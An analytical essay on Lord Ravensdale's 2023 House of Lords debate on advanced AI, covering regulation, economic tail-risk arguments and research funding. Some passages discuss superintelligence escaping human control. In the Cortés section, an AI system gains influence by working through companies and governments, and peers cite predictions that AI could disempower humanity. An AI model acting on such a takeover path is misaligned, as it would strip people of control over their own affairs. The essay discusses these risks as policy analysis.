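# Lord Ravensdale's speeches on artificial intelligence in the House of Lords

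## Lord Ravensdale and the Lords debate of July 2023

Lord Ravensdale (Daniel Mosley) is a British engineer in the nuclear industry and a member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. On 24 July 2023 he opened and closed a Lords debate on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In his opening speech, he described the benefits he expected from AI, warned that a superintelligence might one day emerge, and then proposed a research body and a law. The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record, lists this as his only debate involving the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AI.

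Ravensdale works for AtkinsRéalis, an engineering consultancy that was called Atkins at the time of the debate. Peers declare an interest when their job relates to the subject under discussion, and in July 2023 he declared his as a project director at the firm. By May 2025, he was declaring an interest as a chief engineer in the nuclear industry, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Nuclear Energy Generation* (2025). Marketing Nottingham's *The Lord Ravensdale* lists his specialism as nuclear safety and the design of pressurised water reactors, the most common type of nuclear power reactor.

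The House of Lords Act 1999 removed most hereditary peers, who inherit their titles, but let up to 92 of them stay. When one of the 92 left, a by-election filled the place. Ravensdale won one of these by-elections in March 2019, and UK Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale* dates his membership from 3 April that year. A new Act later ended the arrangement. Hereditary peers lost their right to sit on 29 April 2026, as the House of Lords Library explains, though the government offered some of them life peerages, which their children do not inherit. The UK government's *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026) lists Ravensdale among the Crossbenchers, and he became Baron Ravensdale of Little Eaton on 12 June 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Latest civil service & public affairs moves*. He is still called Lord Ravensdale because members of the House use the more senior of their titles.

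Most of his parliamentary work has been on energy and climate. The UK government's *Citations for peerages May 26* (2026) credits him with amendments that added climate duties to a planning law and opened renewable fuel schemes to more clean energy sources. It also mentions a successful proposal for an inquiry into social mobility, but it does not mention AI.

### The debate

On 24 July 2023, the House of Lords debated Lord Ravensdale's motion to take note "of the ongoing development of advanced artificial intelligence", along with "associated risks and potential approaches to regulation within the UK and internationally". Volume 832 of *House of Lords* (2023) in Hansard, the official report of the UK Parliament, covers the sitting, and Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces the text of the debate.

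A motion to take note lets the Lords debate a subject without deciding anything. UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) calls the occasion a general debate, in which members use their experience to draw the government's attention to concerns. The record ends with "Motion agreed", but this committed no minister to any action.

The debate ran from 15:53 until shortly after 18:47, about three hours. Ravensdale opened it with a ten-minute speech. Most other speakers had about half that, and Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, observed that "Five minutes is not long to discuss the possible extinction of humanity". Viscount Camrose, the junior minister for AI and intellectual property, replied for the government at 18:30. Ravensdale then closed with a short second speech.

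Twenty-eight members spoke. Fifteen of them, including Ravensdale, were Crossbenchers, who belong to no party group. The others were six Labour peers, five Conservatives (including Camrose), one Liberal Democrat and one bishop. Lord Bassam of Brighton, who spoke for the Labour opposition, remarked on how far the Crossbenchers outnumbered speakers from the parties, and attributed this to their independence and expertise. The debate also began as a Crossbench idea. Ravensdale said at the outset that it was "not just my debate", since several Crossbenchers had made submissions on the topic, including Baroness Kidron, Lord Harries of Pentregarth and Lord Patel. Of these three, only Harries spoke in the debate.

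Most speakers kept to a field they knew. Lord Kakkar, who chaired a group of London hospitals, talked about patient data. Lord Anderson of Ipswich, who had just reviewed surveillance law for the government, described how the intelligence agencies use machine learning. The Earl of Devon, an intellectual property lawyer, spoke about copyright, and Viscount Colville of Culross, a television producer, spoke about journalism. In his closing speech, Ravensdale said this was what he had hoped for, and that no other organisation could have brought such varied knowledge to the question. The range made the debate hard to sum up, and LBC's *House of Lords could be replaced by bots with ‘higher productivity’* (2023), published that evening, led on a joke by Lord Londesborough, who had wondered whether "Peerbots" with lower running costs might one day replace the members.

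### Why July 2023

Ravensdale wanted the debate partly because of the technology itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text and can then write fluently on almost any subject. Ravensdale thought some of them could probably pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Their progress had revived the question of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He also said Parliament should be talking about AI "a lot more than we are".

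Lord Skidelsky, another Crossbencher, went further later that afternoon and said that ChatGPT already passed the Turing test. His evidence was a moral philosophy essay that a friend who taught the subject had got ChatGPT to write and had sent to colleagues. One of them found it "uncannily human" and gave it a lower second. The result was striking for a chatbot of early 2023, but Ravensdale's "likely" was safer, because nobody had to tell the machine from a person in conversation, as the Turing test requires.

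His other reason was timing. Ravensdale thought events had partly overtaken the government's March 2023 White Paper on AI regulation. Ministers seemed to be rethinking, so this was the time for the House to give its views.

The House of Lords Library (2023) wrote a briefing for the debate that sets out what the White Paper proposed. There would be no new AI regulator and, to begin with, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own fields:

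- safety, which takes in security and technical robustness
- transparency, including how far anyone can explain what a system does
- fairness
- accountability, with proper governance of the systems in use
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a decision and get a remedy

For example, Kakkar told the House that the medicines regulator already handled AI tools in much the same way as medical devices. Under the White Paper, it would continue to do so while applying the five principles. The government argued that a regulator who knows the field can judge what fairness or safety requires there, and that rigid legal duties might hold back innovation. It expected to place a duty on regulators later to have regard to the principles, but said it would not do so if the voluntary version worked. The government would also carry out a few central functions, such as monitoring risks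 and scanning for new ones, to cover what individual regulators missed.

The scheme's weak point was any use of AI that fell outside every regulator's field. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI, told the House that the scheme amounted to "toothless exhortation" where a regulator existed and to a complete failure to regulate where none did. The White Paper conceded that some risks would arise in the gaps between regulators. It relied on the central functions to identify those risks, but they had no powers of their own to make a company address them.

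So had events overtaken the White Paper? A good deal had certainly happened in four months. In March more than 1,000 AI experts, researchers and backers signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the creation of giant AI systems. In June Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, published a joint report that called for a reshaping of the state around science and technology. It described AI as "the most important technology of our generation", and Ravensdale used the same words in his speech. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn. The government also moved to dissolve its advisory AI Council and set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million and the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as chair. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose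 AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks.)

Even the purpose of the Taskforce was unsettled. According to the Library, the £100 million was for building a British model like ChatGPT, for use in the health service and elsewhere. But the science department said in a statement on 7 July that the Taskforce would advance work on AI safety and research. Those are rather different jobs, and Clement-Jones was still asking the minister on 24 July what the Taskforce was for.

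Ravensdale was right that the government's emphasis had changed. The Library's briefing cites a *Guardian* report of June 2023 on a "change of tone", which said ministers had talked mostly about AI's benefits and were now talking about its risks. The legal position had not changed. Camrose defended the White Paper's approach as proportionate and adaptable. He called it a first step and said the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed", but he announced no new law.

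### The case for the benefits

Ravensdale argued for AI's benefits before discussing its dangers, using an example from his work. Several years earlier, one of his projects had to move a nuclear reactor's full design records, hundreds of thousands of documents, from one computer system to its replacement. Someone proposed having eight graduate engineers transfer them by hand, which Ravensdale thought "a terrible waste of talent". Some of the firm's young engineers instead wrote a program that operated the software through the same screens a human user would. It finished in months and, by his account, saved hundreds of thousands of pounds and thousands of hours of engineering work.

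The figures are consistent. Eight people working a normal year put in about 13,000 hours and, if each costs £40,000 in pay and overheads, cost £320,000 in total. The savings he described are about what one would expect if the manual job had needed most of a year. Since the program also took months, it may have helped more by freeing eight engineers for other work than by finishing the job sooner.

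It is less clear that the story is about AI. Ravensdale described "effectively a software robot", and nothing in his account suggests that it learned anything. Programs that click through screens according to fixed rules were in use well before large language models. He seems to have known this, because he added that industry was only now starting to couple such automation with machine learning, so that a system could use past experience to resolve discrepancies in the data. The example is good evidence that software can take over tedious clerical work, but the claim that AI will extend this to less predictable work was a forecast in 2023.

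Ravensdale made the point more generally using the pin factory in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith described how workers who each do one or two steps in making a pin can together produce thousands of times more than they could alone. Ravensdale accepted the economic logic but pointed to the drudgery of such work. He argued that AI could take on the repetitive tasks and free people for "more value-added work, increasing human happiness along with it".

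Whether that follows depends a lot on who is being freed. The eight graduates had engineering to get back to, but a repetitive task may be a clerk's whole job. The Library's briefing cites a 2021 PwC study, commissioned by the government, which estimated that about 7% of UK jobs faced a high probability of automation within five years and just under 30% within twenty. Lower-paid clerical and process work was the most exposed. PwC expected the long-run effect on total employment to be broadly neutral, which is compatible with Ravensdale's optimism, but many people could still lose one job and not be qualified for the next.

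Baroness Primarolo, a Labour peer, raised a more awkward objection, based on workplaces that already used the technology. She described workers at Amazon's site in Coventry, on £10.50 an hour, whose employer held them to targets they could never know. Royal Mail staff had to carry digital assistants that they felt were tracking devices. In both cases the repetitive work remained, and employers used the technology to set its pace and watch staff, which resembles a stricter pin factory. Camrose replied that employment, data protection, human rights and health and safety law already covered such uses, and pointed to the White Paper's principle of contestability and redress, though workers can hardly contest a target they don't know.

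The size of the economic gain was also in doubt. Londesborough said people had expected a similar boost from the digital revolution, but UK growth in the decade before the pandemic averaged only 1.8% a year, of which 1.2 points came from longer hours, 0.5 from capital investment and 0.1 from innovation and better working practices. This shows that a technology can change how almost everyone works without raising output per hour much, though it doesn't show that AI will disappoint in the same way, and Londesborough himself thought the economy badly needed it. Camrose's evidence on jobs was thinner. He cited a World Economic Forum report in which 50% of organisations expected AI to create job growth and 25% expected job losses, but those figures didn't measure how many jobs each organisation had in mind.

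The evidence that most directly challenges Ravensdale's argument is in the Library's briefing. In March 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an analysis of which occupations were most exposed to large language models. It found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. Exposure was higher in jobs that rely on writing and programming, and lower in those that rely on science and critical thinking. Ravensdale describes machines doing the dull work while people move up to something more valuable. If OpenAI's analysis is right, machines could also do some of that more valuable work, including the kind of programming his young engineers did to spare their colleagues the copying.

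## The argument for taking superintelligence seriously

After the benefits, Ravensdale turned to "the flip side", by which he meant risks "all the way up to existential risks". In Parallel Parliament's text of the debate, his argument takes only a few sentences and has four steps:

1. There had been "much hyperbole around AI risk", but the risks still deserved serious attention.
2. The world is "radically uncertain", a term he credited to the economists Mervyn King and John Kay.
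3. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, had made a "very elegant argument" for spending heavily on climate change now because of how bad the worst cases could be.
4. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, so society should "invest appropriately" and regulate.

He defined a superintelligence as something that "far exceeds human intellectual capabilities in every area". A machine could fall well short of this and still do great harm. Google DeepMind's scale of AI ability, which Tarassenko (2026) described to the Lords in *Superintelligent AI Debate*, has five levels and starts with an unskilled human. Ravensdale gave no probability, and no date beyond "perhaps one day in the coming decades", so his case rests heavily on Weitzman's reasoning. If that reasoning works for AI, a low probability does not justify doing nothing.

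### Weitzman's tail-risk argument

Economists usually weigh an uncertain danger by its expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The worst outcomes are normally so improbable that leaving them out changes the total little. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) examines the exceptions, which depend on how fast probabilities fall compared with how fast damages rise as outcomes become more extreme.

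An invented example shows how much the expected loss depends on whether the chance of a disaster falls faster than the loss grows. Suppose a disaster has a severity x of at least 1, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², and the loss is x³. Each doubling of x cuts the chance to a quarter but multiplies the loss by eight. This distribution has a fat tail, whereas in a thin tail the chance falls much faster, for example as e^(1−x), which drops by 63% with each extra unit of severity. The table shows how much each range of severity adds to the expected loss.

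| Severity | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 4 to 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 8 to 16 | 16 | 0.7 |
| 16 to 32 | 32 | 0.002 |

The thin-tailed column's total never exceeds 16, while the fat-tailed column's total grows without limit. An analyst who stopped at severity 8 would have found expected losses of 15.3 for the thin-tailed danger and 14 for the fat-tailed one, and would have concluded that the thin-tailed danger was slightly worse.

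*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that ignorance is enough to give a real danger a fat tail. Suppose the growth of future consumption follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and because extreme events are rare, those observations can never quite exclude a much wider curve. When Weitzman averaged over all the possible widths, the bell curve became a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fat tails.

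The other half of the theorem concerns the value of consumption to people who have very little of it. If y is the logarithm of future consumption, the value of one extra unit is proportional to e^(−ηy), where η measures aversion to risk. As y falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability of such a low y shrinks only as a power of y. For any finite number of observations, the growth in value outweighs the fall in probability, so there is no upper limit on how much society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

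Since nobody would pay an infinite amount, he put a floor under consumption that depends on how highly society values its own survival. The answers can still be enormous. For example, if society values survival at 1,000 times current consumption per person and faces a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, it should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the danger. With η equal to 2 and today's consumption equal to 1, the utility of consuming C is 1,001 − 1/C, and extinction has a utility of zero. Life today therefore has a utility of 1,000. A 0.5% chance of extinction reduces expected utility to 995, which is also the utility of living on a sixth of today's consumption.

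### Nordhaus's objection and the reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had pioneered the economics of climate change, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which do not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explained that a fat tail isn't sufficient for the theorem to apply, because losses must also rise fast enough. In the invented example, if the loss were x instead of x³, the same fat tail would give an expected loss of only 2.

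He then looked for evidence that the tails were fat enough to matter. Using falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated that the theorem would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. He also thought ice-core data could put an upper limit of about 12°C on estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and any such limit rules out an infinite result.

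Nordhaus also pointed out an absurd implication of Weitzman's utility function. If an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the function implies that society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). The theorem does not include policies for reducing the risk. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, their severity would be no reason to spend money trying to stop them.

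In reply, Weitzman (2009) noted in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in all his models, so if its behaviour at the extremes was arbitrary, Nordhaus's moderate conclusions were too. Two years later Weitzman called infinity a "side show". One can always cap the losses or cut off the tail, but the answer then depends on where one does so, and nobody has good grounds for choosing.

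His climate figures illustrate this. He fitted a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve so that both gave an even chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 3°C of warming and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C was 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve and below one in a million on the thin-tailed one. It is hard to tell from evidence about likely outcomes which curve is right, yet the two imply very different policies.

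Nordhaus is more convincing than Weitzman about infinity, but Ravensdale needs only the point that the calculations are fragile, and Weitzman is more convincing about that. However, Ravensdale described Weitzman as giving a rationale for "investing large amounts of money today", which is firmer than Weitzman's own conclusion. Weitzman thought fat tails favoured more aggressive climate policy, but admitted that he did not know how much more.

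### Does it carry over to AI?

Economists had connected climate change and AI before Ravensdale did. Weitzman had listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes that might compare with climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" as one of the exotic events that justify attention to tail risks. Weitzman ranked climate change above the others, though he admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He gave detailed reasons for ranking it above genetically modified crops and asteroids, but none for ranking it above runaway computer systems.

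The tail is hard to estimate. For climate change, Weitzman had 22 published studies of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and ice cores recording 800,000 years of greenhouse gas levels. Even so, he called his figures for extreme warming "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Nobody has a comparable record of superintelligences. The nearest thing to an estimate in the Lords debate came from Lord St John of Bletso, a Crossbencher, who had heard on a podcast that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction through failure to control AI. It is striking that experts hold this opinion, but a poll of opinions is not a measurement like those taken from ice cores.

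Weitzman argued that extreme events become harder to ignore as their probabilities become less certain. By that reasoning alone, the lack of data would make superintelligence more worrying than climate change, but it would do the same for any disaster that someone can describe and nobody can exclude. Weitzman guarded against this by pointing to a physical mechanism, in which warming could release methane from permafrost and the seabed and so cause more warming. The equivalent for AI would be an account of how a machine might come to exceed human abilities and then escape human control. The largest gap in Ravensdale's argument is that he gave no such account and mentioned only "massive increases in digital compute", meaning computing power.

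A different problem is that King and Kay's argument conflicts with Weitzman's, yet Ravensdale used both within three sentences, as if one supported the other. King, a former governor of the Bank of England who is now a Crossbench peer, and Kay argue in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty* that for many important questions nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone give each a meaningful probability, and that it is a mistake to pretend otherwise. Weitzman was uncertain about the probabilities but expressed that uncertainty as further probabilities. His theorem concerns expected utility, which cannot be defined without them. If King and Kay are right about superintelligence, no one can calculate its expected loss, finite or infinite.

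A weaker claim that avoids the conflict is that an unlikely disaster, or one whose probability nobody knows, can still deserve money and attention if it would be severe enough and the money would do some good. King and Kay could accept this, because they favour plans that work in many possible futures. Weitzman's practical advice was fairly close to theirs. He wanted more research on the extremes and more contingency planning, and he wanted economists to be less confident in their calculations.

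The weaker claim has some force even without fat tails. Weitzman used a common American estimate that people value avoiding a risk of death at about $10 million per life. On that basis, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $10 to each person, or more than $3 billion for the United States as a whole. Removing a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth $10,000 each. So quite small probabilities are enough to support a serious research programme, provided the programme would remove the risk. But the two figures differ a thousandfold only because the probabilities do, and the argument gives no way to choose a probability, so it supports doing something without establishing how much.

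The argument also does not settle when to act. Ravensdale said that climate change unfolds over decades or centuries, while AI was developing at "an incredible pace". Weitzman thought that waiting to learn more would be sensible if people could quickly reverse the damage, but that carbon dioxide stays in the air too long for this. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, so waiting may be reasonable in that case. The case for acting early is strongest for an AI system that nobody could withdraw, and if such a system could arrive quickly, there might be little time to learn.

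### Cortés and the Aztecs

Ravensdale said that the "technological singularity", a point at which AI-driven change escapes human control, has no historical parallel, but he suggested that the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs might be instructive. He told the House that the Aztecs had lived in much the same way for "many thousands of years". Then Hernán Cortés's fleet appeared in 1519, and "within months" a few hundred men had conquered an empire of millions. Ravensdale wanted to avoid "a version of the white sails of Cortés on our own horizon".

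Much of this is wrong. Farming societies in the region did go back thousands of years, but the Aztecs founded their capital, Tenochtitlan, in about 1325. Their empire began as an alliance of three cities in 1428, so it was less than a century old when Cortés landed, and it had been expanding for most of that time. The conquest took more than two years. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and took the emperor, Moctezuma, captive, which may be what Ravensdale had in mind. But the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in June 1520, inflicting heavy losses, and the city fell only in August 1521 after a long siege.

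The few hundred Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, chiefly from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never managed to conquer. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor. Without the allies and the epidemic, the Spaniards might well have lost.

The comparison with Cortés and the Aztecs is poor evidence that greater intelligence wins. Cortés was no cleverer than Moctezuma. He had steel, horses, guns, local allies and the help of a disease he did not understand. The Spanish also came to the Aztecs from outside, whereas people build AI and can decide how to build it. The example is also selective, because people don't draw the same lesson about technology from the Spanish expedition that Maya fighters drove off in 1517.

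The accurate history still supports a more specific worry. A small Spanish force took over a large society mainly by recruiting people inside it, who had good reasons of their own to help but ended up under Spanish rule too. A powerful AI system might likewise gain influence through companies and governments that each expected to benefit, without having to overpower anyone. Moctezuma also had a year's warning, since his officials reported Spanish ships off the coast in 1518, but it didn't save the empire. This fits Ravensdale's plea for early preparation better than his own version, in which the sails appear without warning.

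### The replies in the Chamber

Lord Fairfax of Cameron devoted his speech to existential risk and went well beyond Ravensdale. AI researchers, he said, had made no significant progress on keeping advanced systems under control, despite two decades of effort. This went some way towards supplying the mechanism missing from Ravensdale's speech. He said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, thought AI might become able to disempower humanity within five to twenty years. He also quoted a statement, signed by senior academics and the leaders of several AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Would anyone board an aeroplane, he asked, if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing? Most people would not, but engineers can base such a figure on tests and past crashes, and AI researchers can't. (Fairfax had not calmed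 down by January 2026, when he told the House of Lords that there might be "a window of only, say, five years" to act.)

Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, called the singularity "no longer hypothetical but inevitable". His only argument was that technology advances exponentially, which is weak evidence of where the advance will end. The danger he described was a more familiar one, AI in the hands of autocrats and nihilists.

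Other peers were more sceptical. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative chair of the Lords committee on communications and digital matters, didn't want "scaremongering about the future" to distract from present opportunities and risks. Fairfax claimed that people who talk of scaremongering are defending their commercial interests, but this hardly fits Stowell, who was suspicious of the technology companies and wanted to stop power concentrating in their hands. Lord Giddens, a Labour peer and sociologist, did not wholly agree with Hinton that AI threatens humanity's existence. He argued that science depends on social institutions, which machines can't simply replace. He may be right about science, but an AI system could do great damage without replacing it.

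St John quoted the alarming poll but said he was not alarmed himself. He saw no existential threat while developers focused on narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and he regarded general AI as still theoretical. This was weak reassurance even in July 2023. ChatGPT could already write essays, translate and program, so "narrow" was no longer a good description of what companies were building.

Lord Rees of Ludlow, an astronomer and Crossbencher, gave the most useful reply. He conceded that talk of extinction "may be scaremongering", and he worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about dependence on connected networks. If AI failed in the systems that run electricity, satellite navigation or the internet, the breakdown could spread around the world. He compared the potential threat from misuse or malfunction to a pandemic in scale. This is also a tail risk, but it is easier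 to study because networks already fail and engineers can learn from the failures.

Speaking for the government, Camrose took the possibility seriously but did not say how likely he thought it was. He said some risks "may be difficult to quantify and measure", and gave the example of superintelligence putting humanity in danger. He said the government should consider such risks carefully and address them "where appropriate", and that the White Paper's central functions would identify and monitor existential risks along with others. His position is close to the weaker form of Ravensdale's argument, since he treated an unmeasured risk as a reason to monitor it and gave no threshold for doing more.

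Ravensdale returned to the subject in his closing speech. Fairfax's warning had reminded him of a short conversation about AI with his eight-year-old son, who had concluded, "We should stop inventing it, Daddy. I think we would be all right". Ravensdale said that people should sometimes listen to the wisdom of children and reflect on it. Three hours earlier he had asked for more public investment in AI research, so he was not proposing a ban.

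## The proposals for research, regulation and funding

Ravensdale based his proposals on the view that government "cannot effectively regulate something that they do not adequately understand". He doubted that ministers, or anyone in the Chamber, had a complete plan for regulating AI, so he asked for "a sovereign research capability". Public researchers in Britain would study advanced AI for themselves, and the rules would develop alongside their work. In Parallel Parliament's text, he ended by calling his ideas "the bones of an AI Bill", which would set up a research organisation, give regulators their initial powers and provide the funding.

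Much of what Ravensdale proposed follows a report published six weeks earlier. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) argued that government cannot effectively regulate "something it neither understands nor can predict", and that nobody could yet lay out a definitive plan. It also argued that funding no national AI laboratory would be better than funding one too small to matter. Ravensdale likewise told the House to commit fully or "not press on with it at all". He mentioned the report only in connection with its proposed laboratory.

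Ravensdale stated the premise too strongly. Lord Rees compared AI with medicines in the same debate, and medicines regulators make companies run trials and then judge the results, but don't discover drugs themselves. Nuclear regulators, whom Ravensdale would know well, similarly expect the operator to show that a reactor is safe. Judging evidence takes expertise, but less than producing it. The comparison fails because everyone broadly agrees on what a good drug trial looks like, whereas in 2023 nobody had a test that could show an advanced AI model was safe. The need to invent such tests is a good reason to want research before, or at least alongside, detailed regulation.

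### A research body modelled on ARIA

Ravensdale had helped to shape the law that created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. He suggested either a separate organisation modelled on ARIA, which he called "ARIA-AI", or more money for a part of ARIA that would focus on AI.

ARIA has unusual freedom for a public body. Ministers provide its budget, appoint its chair and can give it directions on national security grounds, but they don't choose its projects. ARIA hires programme directors, usually scientists or engineers, who pick a problem and decide which outside teams to fund. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 lets it favour research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. ARIA is also exempt from the usual public procurement rules and the Freedom of Information Act.

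This appealed to Ravensdale because he wanted people to "learn by doing", and thought that neither a government department nor a traditional public research organisation could move fast enough or attract the right staff. Pay was an obvious difficulty. DeepMind, Google's London AI company, spent £473 million on staff in 2019, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, and many leading researchers in the field earned £1 million a year or more. Blair and Hague also doubted the existing institutions. They wanted to end the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, because they thought it had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge.

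His examples don't quite support his conclusion, though. He wanted ARIA-AI to have the sort of focus that the American agencies DARPA and ARPA-E have on defence and energy. But DARPA is part of the US Department of Defense, and ARPA-E is part of the Department of Energy. Both succeed inside departments because their managers have room to make their own decisions, so that freedom seems to matter more than whether an agency sits inside a department.

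A dedicated AI budget within ARIA also went against Blair and Hague's advice. They wanted ARIA to have at least £2 billion a year but opposed earmarking any of it for AI, because the agency was meant to choose its own subjects. Their proposed laboratory, Sentinel, would be a separate institution with ARIA's freedoms and its own building and researchers, who would examine the most capable models and work out how to control them. ARIA mostly pays other people to do research, so a government that copied it closely could fund plenty of good science and still employ few people who understood the latest models.

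Ravensdale had called research and regulation "different sides of the same coin". Lord Harries objected that they must stay close but are "in fact separate functions". He had sat on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research. Leading scientists there look for new developments around the world and report to a committee, which considers the legal and ethical consequences. Harries wanted the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce to do something similar for AI and then pass its concerns to the regulators in each field. He didn't think a new AI regulator was necessary yet, though he said the time might come.

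His example shows that a regulator can keep up with a science without doing the research. It also shows that one organisation can do both research and regulation, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. But ARIA's particular freedoms strengthen Harries's case. A research funder should be willing to fail often, and it can reasonably keep some of its papers private. Few people would want that tolerance of failure, or that privacy, in the body that decides whether a powerful AI system is safe to release.

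### Putting the five principles into law

Ravensdale proposed only modest changes to regulation. He called the White Paper's approach "pretty sensible" and suggested that, "as a minimum", the government should put its five principles on a statutory footing. He said this would give regulators "enhanced powers to address the risks of AI".

A law could require regulators to take account of safety or fairness without giving them the power to demand a company's test results, fine it or stop it releasing a model. Those powers would need separate clauses, and Ravensdale didn't describe any. A duty on existing regulators also wouldn't close the gaps between their remits. This matters for his argument about superintelligence, because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't clearly fall under the medicines regulator, the financial regulator or any other.

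Legislating soon is also in some tension with the premise that government doesn't yet understand AI. Ravensdale argued that AI was moving so fast that work on "initial regulatory frameworks" had to begin at once. Broad principles suit that purpose, since a legislator can require accountability without knowing how a model works. The proposal is therefore consistent, but the law it calls for is modest given that he had just compared AI to the arrival of Cortés.

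### Checking the figures

Ravensdale used two figures to show how much investment he had in mind. He said that even if the government reached exascale computing by 2026, as it planned, all its public computers together could train "only one GPT-4 scale model", which OpenAI had managed four years earlier. Blair and Hague had made nearly the same claim, that in 2026 the state would have roughly the computing power GPT-4 had needed in 2022, spread across different uses. They showed no calculation, but cited the research group Epoch AI and an essay by James Phillips in their footnotes. Phillips also worked on the report, which the PDF edition credits to Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023).

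The claim is simple to check. An exascale computer performs 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and a year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so it can perform about 3.2 × 10²⁵ calculations a year. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵. At full speed, the computer could therefore train a model like GPT-4 about one and a half times in a year. In practice, large training runs achieve perhaps a third of the chips' theoretical speed, so it would complete only about half of the training in that time.

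Exascale normally refers to a computer's speed with 64-bit numbers, which are precise to about 16 digits. Engineers and weather forecasters often need that precision, but AI developers mostly don't and train their models with 16-bit numbers, which the same chips handle much faster. On Frontier, the American machine that first reached exascale in the standard test, the theoretical 16-bit speed is about twelve times the measured 64-bit speed.

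| Assumption about the exascale computer | Calculations in a year | GPT-4s in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, full speed | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |
| 64-bit, a third of full speed | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |
| 16-bit at twelve times the speed, a third of it achieved | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6 |

The last row is the realistic one. If AI developers got a sixth of the machine's time, they could train about one GPT-4 a year, so Blair and Hague's version is reasonable given their remark about different uses. Ravensdale left out that remark and did not specify a period. Taken literally, his version is too pessimistic, because the computer could train more models after the first.

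His underlying point was stronger than his figure. Blair and Hague reported that the computing power used for leading models was doubling roughly every six months. After four years at that rate, the leading model of 2026 would need 256 times as much computing power as GPT-4, and the exascale computer would take about 43 years to train it. They doubted that growth would fully keep up that pace. If the doubling took a year instead, training would still take more than two and a half years.

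Training a leading model is a demanding test of a country's independence in AI, but a government may be able to regulate AI even if its country cannot train such a model. Researchers can study a model for a small fraction of what it cost to train, provided the company gives them access.

The other figure was DeepMind's budget, which Ravensdale mistakenly put at about £1 billion a year "before DeepMind was acquired by Google". Google bought the company in 2014, as TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) recounts, and City A.M.'s *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time* gives the price as £400 million. A start-up that spent £1 billion a year is unlikely to have sold for that.

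Blair and Hague had written that DeepMind's budget was about £1 billion "prior to its merger with Google". They probably meant its 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research team. The AI Now Institute explains that DeepMind had until then remained a separate entity within Google, and DeepMind's accounts for 2024 confirm the year of the merger. Ravensdale seems to have taken "merger" to mean Google's purchase of DeepMind, which moved the figure back by nine years.

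With the date corrected, £1 billion is plausible. City A.M. reports turnover of £266 million and a loss of £477 million for 2019, which implies costs of about £740 million. For 2020 it reports a profit of £44 million on turnover of £868 million. The £868 million looks like a slip for £826 million, because the article also reports a rise in turnover of just over £560 million. The lower figure implies costs of about £780 million, which could easily have reached £1 billion by 2023.

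The mistake affects the argument because Ravensdale's wording implies that an independent British laboratory spent on this scale alone. DeepMind spent that much because it had the backing of Google, one of the world's richest companies. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes access to Google's money as the great advantage of the sale. The figure is still a fair guide to what a rival would have to spend.

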